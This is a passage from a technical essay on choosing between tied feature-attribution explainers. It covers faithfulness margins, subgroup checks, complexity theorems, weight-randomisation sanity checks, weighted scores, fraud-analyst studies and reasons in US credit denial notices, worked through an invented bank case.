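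With the right feature first, agreement with the original predictions falls from 100% to 50% and stays there, so the area is 0.625. With the wrong feature first, agreement stays at 100% and then falls to 50%, so the area is 0.875. Lower scores are better, and the overall scores depend on the size of the self-employed group.

| Self-employed applicants | Explainer A | Explainer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
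| 50% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 5% | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.003 |

With a margin of 0.02, the explainers tie when 5% of applicants are self-employed. More data won't change that, because with 2,500 applicants the 95% interval for the difference in faithfulness is already about 0.009 to 0.016, entirely within the margin. A's globalness is 1 and B's is 0.9 (at order 1, treating each explanation as a set of features), so the tiebreaker selects A, which is wrong about every self-employed applicant.

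A is simpler because it gives the small group the majority's explanation, so the tiebreaker always favors it, whereas a coin toss would favor it half the time. Replacing the rarest explanations reduces variety without lowering average faithfulness much, so a preference for global explainers will tend to work against small groups.

The best check is to find the inputs on which the tied explainers disagree and score those separately. Applicants whose features A and B rank the same way add nothing to the difference in scores, so all of it comes from the other 5%, where the gap is 0.25. A sample of 2,500 would include about 125 of these applicants, enough to put the gap between roughly 0.21 and 0.29.

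The practitioner can run this check without knowing in advance which group is at risk. But if they search many groups for the largest gap, it is again better to find the group in one half of the sample and measure the gap in the other half.

Showing that two explainers tie within a small group takes much more data than showing that they tie overall. If the differences vary as much as they do here, an interval narrow enough for a margin of 0.02 requires at least 600 members of the group. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, that means a sample of about 12,000. With less data, the practitioner should treat the comparison for the group as undecided, even if the overall tie is secure.

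### A simple explanation must be wrong somewhere

A much simpler explanation of a complicated model can't be right everywhere. Rao treats an explanation as a function $g$ that imitates the model $F$. The complexity $K$ of each is again the length of its shortest program. The complexity gap theorem states that

$$K(g) < K(F) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq F(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If $g$ and $F$ agreed on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $F$, so $F$ couldn't require a longer one.

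The theorem guarantees only that the explainer is wrong on at least one input, which may never occur in practice, such as an applicant aged 400. Rao's argument that the average error over real inputs must be above zero fails if the model is complicated only on inputs that never occur. Rao's lower bound on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is a complete reversal for a model that approves or denies loans but may be practically nothing for a model that returns a probability.

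Rao argues that the errors can also be numerous. If a model's yes-or-no answers are random, an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That limit covers anything a person would want to read, so a practitioner whose short explanation agrees with the model on 99% of inputs knows that the model's answers are far from random. Rao wrongly extends the claim to any explanation that is even slightly simpler than the full list. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about 1.05 million possible inputs, and an explanation that lists the model's answers for a million of them can be wrong for at most the remaining 4.6%.

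When two explanations tie, both are usually much simpler than the model, so both must be wrong somewhere. The theorem doesn't imply that the simpler one is wrong more often. Allowing more complexity can only improve the best explanation available, but neither candidate has to be the best of its length, and a long rule can easily be worse than a short one. Their measured error rates are much better evidence of which one is wrong more often.

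The theorem also has little to do with feature attributions. A list of scores for one applicant doesn't imitate the model. A program that computes Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores has to run the model, so it isn't simpler than the model in Rao's sense.

Rao offers some support for choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error, because extra complexity eventually brings diminishing returns. But the theorem behind this applies only above some unspecified level of complexity. Once an explanation can be as complex as the model, it can copy the model exactly, so there is nothing left to gain and the theorem is trivially true. It doesn't establish diminishing returns for the simpler explanations that people use.

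Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result about four things that people want or face at once: a complicated task, a model that performs well, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. All four can't hold together. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{bits in the explanation}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right]$$

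Here $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct output $Y$ for the input $X$, and $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ from $X$. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode $Y$ in about $-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)$ bits. The explanation and this code are together enough to produce $Y$ from $X$, so their combined length can't be less than $C(Y \mid X)$.

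Suppose the right output for a prompt takes a million bits to describe, but only 200,000 using a good model's probabilities. A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that one prompt would need about 800,000 bits, or roughly 25,000 English words.

The result is much weaker for classifiers. Describing a single loan approval or denial takes about one bit, plus a constant that the inequality already allows for, so even an empty explanation satisfies the inequality. A meaningful limit would require treating thousands of loan decisions as a single output.

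Complete faithfulness is also a very demanding standard, because a fixed program must be able to recover the model's exact probabilities from the explanation. Publishing the model's code and weights would meet it, but Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. Feature attributions and short rules fall far short of the standard, so tied explainers are almost always incomplete. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover incomplete explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer one tied explainer over another.

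The recommendation to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application is sensible, but someone has to decide which errors are acceptable. Even if a short rule agrees with the model on every input in a test sample, the complexity gap theorem makes it likely that they disagree on other inputs.

### The explanation hardly depends on the model

SAGE gives the same explanation for every input, but that explanation still depends on the model. A fixed list of scores used for every input and every model would also have a globalness of 1, but it would explain nothing.

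Heavy smoothing has some of this effect. The model $F(x) = |x|$ has slope −1 below zero and 1 above it. At the inputs −2 and 2, SmoothGrad returns −1 and 1 with $\sigma = 0.1$, but −0.16 and 0.16 with $\sigma = 10$. A constant model would get 0 at both inputs. The heavier smoothing raises globalness but makes these two very different models harder to tell apart.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for explanations that don't depend on the model:

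1. Explain a set of inputs using the trained model.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down.
3. Explain the same inputs again and measure how similar the two sets of explanations are.

If the explanations barely change when the model changes, they can't reveal much about what the model learned. An edge detector is the extreme case because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like that of some popular explainers.

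Gradient saliency passed the test. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods in the MNIST tie, failed because its explanations stayed nearly the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its image of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled almost immediately, so the signed ranking had about zero correlation with the original.

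In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Saliency and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an MNIST image, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that these failures may be due to the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good explanation might highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network. They therefore built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a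 baboon, and only one determined the label.

On these tasks, both saliency and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and the results looked different from those for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer saliency, and that it may be too easy to pass to be useful for distinguishing explainers. Their evidence is mostly example images, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging explanations by eye. Still, the examples show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. A practitioner can use the same idea by running the test on inputs that contain something the model should ignore.

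The choice of similarity measure also matters, especially for smooth explanations. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to several explainers for an image classifier, using 28 images. One explainer, RISE, repeatedly hides random parts of an image and averages the results into a smooth map.

| Explainer | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
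| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

RISE fails badly when its explanations before and after randomisation are compared by cosine similarity, but by the other two measures they are no more alike than chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two nearly flat maps. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though they rank the features in opposite orders. If people use only the ranking, rank correlation is the better measure.

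Flat explanations cause a different problem. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP gave every part of the image the same score once the network's weights were random. This was correct because the network's output no longer depended on the image. Rank correlation is undefined for a flat map, so the researchers set the similarity to 0. But under that convention, an explainer that always gave every feature the same score, whatever the model, would also appear to pass. For very simple explainers, practitioners should check whether the scores themselves change.

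It is also hard to tell whether a correlation of, say, 0.3 between two networks' explanations is high without knowing how similar the explanations of unrelated networks usually are. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) measured this for Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting network. Two differently randomised networks always had more similar explanations than the trained network and a randomised one did, so training had changed the explanations by more than they varied between random networks.

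Sarpong and Commey call weight randomisation a necessary but not sufficient test, which seems right. An explainer that used the model's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass easily. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, still lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity. When explainers have similar faithfulness scores, a clear failure on suitable inputs is a good reason to drop one, but passing isn't evidence that an explainer is more faithful than another that passes.

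### The person choosing may prefer a particular answer

When explainers tie on faithfulness, the person choosing between them has some freedom, which they can misuse. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of a single diabetes prediction. Gradient saliency gives most weight to family history of diabetes. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give weight to glucose, but body mass index counts against diabetes in SHAP's explanation and towards it in the other two. Someone who wanted to play down a feature would have several options.

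The risk grows quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose a lender's model uses sex, and each tied explainer has an independent 20% chance of leaving it out of the explanations. With ten tied explainers or settings, there is an 89% chance that at least one leaves it out. If the lender has to use the simplest explainer by a measure fixed in advance, the chance that the chosen explainer leaves it out is only 20%. A simplicity rule can therefore be useful because it limits the chooser's discretion.

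Even a choice made in good faith can hide a model's use of a protected attribute. If the bank's model used sex instead of turnover for the self-employed, explainer A would still return income for everyone, and the tiebreaker would still select it. A bank that wanted to hide the discrimination could cite the tiebreaker as a respectable reason for choosing A.

A developer can also design a model to mislead explainers. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack from 2019 in which a model uses race or sex to make decisions about real people, but switches to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then reports the harmless feature. Many faithfulness scores are computed by altering inputs in similar ways, so the misleading explanation may score well.

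Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, uses only real inputs:

1. Take the top few features from an input's explanation.
2. Find the inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from the outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input and report how often the prediction is right.

The features in a good explanation should make the model's output easy to predict. The published procedure doesn't exclude the input itself from its neighbours, so the number of neighbours has to be well above one. Otherwise, every explanation gets a nearly perfect score.

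The test of AXE used ten manipulated models, built from a credit dataset and two criminal-justice datasets. For each model, it compared correct explanations, which named the protected attribute, with explanations that named a harmless decoy. It also included two other scores: PGI, which measures how much the output changes when the evaluator alters the most important features, and PGU, which does the same for unimportant features.

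AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten models, while PGI got three wrong and PGU seven. Rawal and colleagues also report scores for explanations that named some other feature, which allows a stricter comparison.

| Score | Protected attribute beat the decoys | Protected attribute beat every alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

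AXE's margins were large, with the correct explanations scoring between 0.955 and 1 and none of the alternatives scoring above 0.8. But the test was fairly easy, because Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand instead of taking them from real explainers, and each model used one protected attribute for everybody.

AXE could miss discrimination against a small group. In the bank example, suppose the model approves self-employed men and denies self-employed women. For a self-employed man, the correct explanation is "sex", so AXE uses other men as his neighbours. About 95% of them are salaried, and the model's decisions for salaried applicants depend on income. With five neighbours, AXE predicts his approval correctly only about 55% of the time. If income and sex are unrelated, the wrong explanation, "income", gets about 50%. Averaged over all applicants, the difference is roughly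 0.002, so the two explainers tie again. If the evaluator takes the neighbours only from the self-employed, "sex" scores 100% and "income" still scores about 50%.

A reviewer who suspects discrimination should therefore ask for results from every tied explainer, with separate scores for each group. The reviewer can also test the model without an explainer, by comparing its decisions for real applicants who are similar except in the protected attribute. Changing the attribute in an applicant's file is easier, but a manipulated model might classify the altered file as artificial.

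## A worked selection from candidates to decision

The order of these checks can change which explainer a practitioner chooses. In this invented example, a bank wants to explain a neural network that approves or denies loans using 40 features. It has four candidate explainers and data from 2,500 applicants that was not used to tune the explainers. Before computing any scores, the bank chose inclusion AUC as the faithfulness score and 0.01 as the margin for a tie. It also chose to measure complexity by entropy for individual explanations and by globalness for the explainer.

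| Explainer | Inclusion AUC (higher is better) | Gap to the top score (95% interval) | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Globalness (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.912 | | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.909 | 0.003 (0.000 to 0.006) | 2.4 | 0.62 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.907 | 0.005 (0.002 to 0.008) | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| SAGE | 0.871 | 0.041 (0.035 to 0.047) | 2.0 | 1.00 |

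SAGE is the simplest candidate on both complexity measures, but it drops out because its gap to the top score is well beyond the margin. The other three are tied, and they stay tied when the bank uses a second reference input.

The bank rules out saliency next. Its explanations are about as spread out as 13 equally weighted features, compared with 11 for SmoothGrad and eight for Integrated Gradients, and they also vary the most between applicants. Saliency is therefore the most complex of the three, however the bank weighs the two kinds of complexity. Saliency and Integrated Gradients are close enough in globalness that a change of units might reverse their order, but SmoothGrad would still be simpler than saliency on both measures.

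Of the last two candidates, Integrated Gradients gives simpler individual explanations. SmoothGrad's explanations have more in common from one applicant to the next, which makes it the simpler explainer. A loan officer explaining one decision to an applicant has a reason to choose Integrated Gradients, provided that the officer's screen shows the whole explanation and not just the top few features. An auditor reviewing the whole model has a reason to choose SmoothGrad.

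Before choosing, the bank looks at the applicants for whom the two explainers rank the features differently. In one half of the sample, most of these applicants are self-employed. For the 62 self-employed applicants in the other half, Integrated Gradients scores 0.90 and SmoothGrad scores 0.80. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.05 to 0.15, so the explainers aren't tied for this group.

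Only 5% of applicants are self-employed, so this gap adds 0.005 to the overall difference. SmoothGrad offsets part of that by scoring about 0.002 higher for everyone else.

The bank therefore chooses Integrated Gradients for both uses. Without the subgroup check, the auditor would have used SmoothGrad and received less faithful explanations for the self-employed. An auditor who still wants more uniform explanations could use SmoothGrad for salaried applicants only, since the two explainers are tied for that group.

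### A weighted sum can select an unfaithful explainer

The bank treated faithfulness as a threshold and considered complexity only afterwards. The main alternative is to add everything into one score. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, do this with AutoXAI, a program that recommends an explainer and its settings. The user says what kind of explanation they need and how much each property matters. AutoXAI then tries different settings and ranks the results by

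$$A = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q$$

Here $c$ is the number of properties, $w_q$ is the weight the user gives to property $q$, and $s_q$ is the explainer's score on it, rescaled using earlier results so that no property dominates just because of its units.

In AutoXAI's first example, a physician wants explanations of a model that predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress. Faithfulness matters most because the decisions are high-stakes, so it gets a weight of 2 and is measured by infidelity. Robustness, which is how little the explanation changes between similar patients, gets 1, and brevity gets 0.5. The table shows three of the LIME settings that AutoXAI ranked.

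| Features shown | Robustness | Faithfulness | Brevity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The least faithful of the three settings ranks first, even though faithfulness has four times the weight of brevity. Going from five features to one lowers faithfulness by 0.235, or 0.47 after weighting, but raises brevity by 1.212, or 0.61 after weighting.

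The ranking is also very sensitive to the weights. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 2 to 2.1 would put the three-feature setting first, and the five-feature setting would come first only with a weight above 4.2. A physician can say that faithfulness matters most, but has no obvious way to choose between 2 and 2.1. Cugny and colleagues suggest showing the physician explanations of several lengths instead of imposing the winner. The rescaled scores also don't show whether the loss of faithfulness is large enough to matter in practice.

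A weighted sum does worse for the bank. Suppose the bank rescales each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weights all three equally.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Entropy | Globalness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| SAGE | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

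SAGE wins even though its rescaled faithfulness is 0, the lowest possible score. The bank could prevent this by giving faithfulness a weight above 1.1, but the weight needed depends on which candidates are compared. If someone adds a random attribution with an inclusion AUC of 0.50 and complexity scores within the range of the others, SAGE's rescaled faithfulness rises to 0.90, because the random attribution now has the lowest score. The weight on faithfulness would then have to exceed 11 for Integrated Gradients to win. Adding a useless candidate shouldn't affect the choice between two others, and using a threshold prevents this.

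One weakness of a threshold is that it makes small differences near the margin decisive. An explainer that scored 0.901 would be excluded even if it were far simpler than the rest, though anyone who would regret losing it has probably set the margin too small. A better explainer can also change which ones count as tied. If a new one scored 0.920, SmoothGrad and saliency would both fall outside the margin.

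Weights are less risky once the bank has removed the unfaithful candidates. It could then use weights to choose between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, because at worst it would pick an explainer slightly more complex than necessary. It would still have to run the subgroup check first.

### Stable rankings and computing cost

Complexity isn't the only way to break a tie. Explainers that use random sampling, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, can rank the features differently each time they explain the same input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure called k-stability for how much of a ranking is repeatable:

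1. Run the explainer many times on the same input. They used 50 runs.
2. Estimate the distribution of each feature's score across the runs.
3. Measure the distance between each pair of features by how little their distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.
4. Find the longest list of top features in which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart. The length of that list is $k$.

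If two features' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A gap of one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.55, and a gap of two gives 0.81.

For example, three features might have average scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a minimum distance of 0.8, the first two features are far enough apart but the second and third are not, so $k$ is 2. But only first place is secure, because the second feature could easily swap places with the third. A $k$ of 1 is even less informative, since a list of one feature has no pairs to compare and every explainer achieves it. A bank that shows applicants four reasons should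 therefore look for a $k$ of at least 5.

Conti and colleagues found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. For a random forest trained on heart-disease data, SHAP had the higher $k$ for 64% of the patients tested and LIME for 26%. On two other datasets, SHAP had the higher $k$ for every input, because it drew enough samples to return nearly identical scores each time.

Stability is a reasonable tiebreaker but a poor substitute for faithfulness, since an explainer that always returned the same list of scores would be perfectly stable. It also favours Integrated Gradients and saliency over SmoothGrad, because they have no random component. SmoothGrad's variation depends partly on how much compute it is given, since averaging over four times as many noisy copies halves it.

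Computing time is easier to compare. Suppose the bank explains 10,000 decisions a day and can compute 1,000 gradients a second. Saliency needs one gradient per decision and would take 10 seconds. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would take about eight minutes, and SmoothGrad with 500 copies about 83 minutes. All three could run overnight, but a slower explainer might matter to a loan officer with an applicant waiting. If computing time were the first tiebreaker, the bank would choose saliency, so it should also decide the order of its tiebreakers in advance.

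Shortcuts that speed up the evaluation of explainers can make ties harder to confirm. Cugny and colleagues cut the time to compute LIME's infidelity from 11.8 seconds to 0.35 by stopping early and reusing previous calculations. But the spread in the result rose from 0.06 to 0.6, around an average of a little over 5. Such shortcuts are fine for eliminating clearly bad candidates, but the practitioner should rerun the full calculation on the finalists.

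### Performance on the real task

The most relevant tiebreaker is whether people do their jobs better with one explainer than with another. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real online purchases that were hard for a fraud model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction, then the transaction and the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) and always listed six features in the same format.

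In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, instead of 50%. The analysts could also pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The main outcome was dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. In one condition, the explanations listed randomly chosen features.

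| Information shown | Accuracy (Jesus and colleagues) | Seconds per decision | Dollar regret (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| With the model's score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
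| Score and random features | | | 9.0% | 56.3 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in decision quality among the three explainers. In the first, analysts were significantly slower with LIME than with TreeInterpreter, but in the second, analysts were fastest on average with LIME. A bank that chose TreeInterpreter for speed after the first experiment would have had little reason to choose it after the second.

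The second experiment also raises the question of whether to show explanations at all. They slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone and didn't significantly reduce losses, and random features did about as well as real explanations. The order of the conditions may have exaggerated some of the differences in time. SHAP came first among the explanations and the random features came near the end, when the analysts may have learned to ignore them. With LIME, the analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% for the score alone, but they passed about as many cases on to senior colleagues.

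In the first experiment, LIME was the simplest explainer in Hill and colleagues' sense, or close to it. Its explanations used 34 of the 111 available features, while SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter 107. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster, and Jesus and colleagues suggest that its lack of variety was the reason. A professional who has seen the same feature in hundreds of explanations may learn little from seeing it again.

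Analysts agreed most often with LIME, on 85% of paired decisions, compared with 69% for TreeInterpreter and 64% for SHAP. More uniform explanations might lead to more uniform decisions, but this is weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with only 13 shared transactions per explainer. Jesus and colleagues also didn't check whether the explainers were equally faithful, so the experiment doesn't directly test the simplicity rule.

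The evidence that more faithful explainers are more useful is poor. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used the prediction test described earlier to compare six explainers of image classifiers with 1,150 people. The table shows people's accuracy relative to that of people who learned without explanations, so 1.20 means 20% higher.

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
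|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

SmoothGrad significantly helped people on the first two tasks, and no explainer significantly helped on the third. Faithfulness, measured by deletion, had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. Simplicity didn't reliably predict usefulness. Explanations that compressed to a smaller image file were more useful on the husky task, but there was no clear pattern on the leaf task. With only six explainers per task, these correlations are rough, and another faithfulness metric might predict usefulness better.

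Faithfulness is still necessary. An explanation that is wrong about the model can make people more confident, and a test of their performance may not include the cases where the error matters. The results suggest treating faithfulness as a minimum requirement and not expecting small improvements beyond that minimum to help anyone.

In the fox task, the explainers' feature attributions highlighted very similar regions for both species, so they didn't reveal what information the model used from those regions. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) addresses this problem with methods that identify the visual concepts a network uses. If every tied explainer fails on the real task, a different kind of explanation may help more than further attempts to break the tie.

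A practitioner who uses task performance as a tiebreaker should include a condition with no explanation and one with random features. The bank would need about 2,600 decisions per explainer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points when accuracy is around 82%. At one minute per decision, that is about 43 hours of work per explainer. Few organisations will do this for every tie, but it may be worthwhile for an explainer that thousands of employees will use for years.

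### Combining the explainers instead of choosing

A practitioner can also avoid the choice by averaging the tied explanations. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the averaged explanation is never further from the ideal explanation than the candidates' mean distance from it. They conclude that combining explainers is better than using one alone, but this doesn't follow from their proof, because if one candidate is exactly right and the other is wrong, the average is worse than the right one.

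Averaging helps most when the candidates make opposite mistakes. For the model $x_1x_2$ described earlier, the explanations $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ tied with an infidelity of 0.333. Their average, $(0.5, 1)$, has an infidelity of 0.167. The first explanation gives the first feature too little importance and the second overstates the effect of removing both features, so the errors partly cancel. Because infidelity is a squared error, an average can never have a higher infidelity than the worse candidate.

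Inclusion AUC has no such guarantee because it depends on the feature ranking, and the average can rank the features in an order that neither explainer gave. The bank should treat a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as a fifth candidate and score it from scratch, including on the self-employed. Before averaging, it would have to put the two sets of attribution scores on a common scale, or the explainer with the larger numbers would dominate. Averaging ranks avoids the scaling problem but discards the sizes of the scores.

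A combined explanation also takes longer to compute. As shown earlier, it can be more complex than either original, or it can hide a disagreement between them. Combining makes more sense when the differences look like noise than when the explanations support conflicting conclusions.

### When the setting fixes the length

In some settings, law or custom largely determines how long an explanation can be. In the United States, a lender that denies someone credit must state the principal reasons. Guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, doesn't require a particular number but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit score, a second law requires it to list the key factors that lowered the score, up to a limit of four, or five in some cases (Federal Register, 2011). Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse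 Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains how the two requirements apply to the same notice. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but a 2026 rule left the duty to give reasons in place.

If every notice lists four reasons, entropy matters as little as it does for a dashboard that shows only the top features. The important difference is which four reasons each explainer selects. Globalness is a risky tiebreaker here too, because SAGE would give every applicant the same four reasons and could cite late payments to someone who has never paid late. The regulator's guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

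Two notices of the same length can be very different. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which a notice has room for two reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use.

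| Reasons in the notice | How the lender might select them | Fall in risk if the applicant fixes both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | Largest Shapley values | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | Largest effect when fixed alone | 4 |
| Credit use, late payments | Largest effect when fixed together | 7 |

Shanklin and colleagues use the example to show that the first notice gives the applicant no reason to check the lender's record of credit use, even if the record is wrong and correcting it would remove 4 points. Choosing reasons by their individual effects is no better, because the second notice counts the same 4 points twice. The third notice does best because its reasons were chosen as a set. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of reasons as a set, so it is a sensible faithfulness score for a notice meant to help people improve their applications.

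The choice of reference input also matters for this purpose. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values relative to an approved applicant, and they used a very strong applicant in their illustration. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a barely approved applicant, for the reason given earlier. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those who scored at or just above the passing mark.

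For these notices, the practitioner can choose the length first, compare explainers on the reasons that appear, and use simplicity to decide between them only if those reasons are equally faithful. The useful measure of simplicity is how easily an applicant can understand the reasons. "Credit use above 80% of the limit" is clearer than a technical ratio, even though each counts as one reason.

### What to record

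Someone else should be able to disagree with the choice without repeating all the work. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports a feature attribution state the assumptions behind it, including what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline the explainer uses, and how it generates altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar recommendation for the faithfulness score and add that the evaluator should justify it. A record for the bank's invented case might look like this.

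| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Loan officers explain single decisions, and auditors review the whole model |
| Candidates | Integrated Gradients (50 steps, with a barely approved applicant as the baseline), SmoothGrad (500 copies, $\sigma = 1$), saliency, SAGE, and every other setting tried |
| Faithfulness test | Inclusion AUC with two reference inputs and a margin of 0.01, all chosen before scoring |
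| Complexity measures | Entropy over 40 features, and sliced globalness after scaling each explainer's attributions to the same average length |
| Results | Scores and intervals for every candidate and for a random ranking |
| Groups | 0.90 against 0.80 for the self-employed, a group found in one half of the sample and tested in the other |
| Decision | Integrated Gradients for both uses, because SmoothGrad is less faithful for the self-employed |
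| Next review | When the bank retrains the model or the mix of applicants changes |

The entry for candidates should include the ones that lost. A reader who sees only the winner can't tell whether the bank compared four explainers or searched through 50 settings for a convenient answer. For the same reason, the bank should record which choices it made before seeing the scores and which it made afterwards.

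Each applicant's scores are also worth keeping, with access restricted if necessary, because a reviewer can then apply a different standard. For example, a reviewer who thinks the margin should be 0.005 would find that the comparisons of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and with saliency are both undecided, and could ask the bank to test more applicants.
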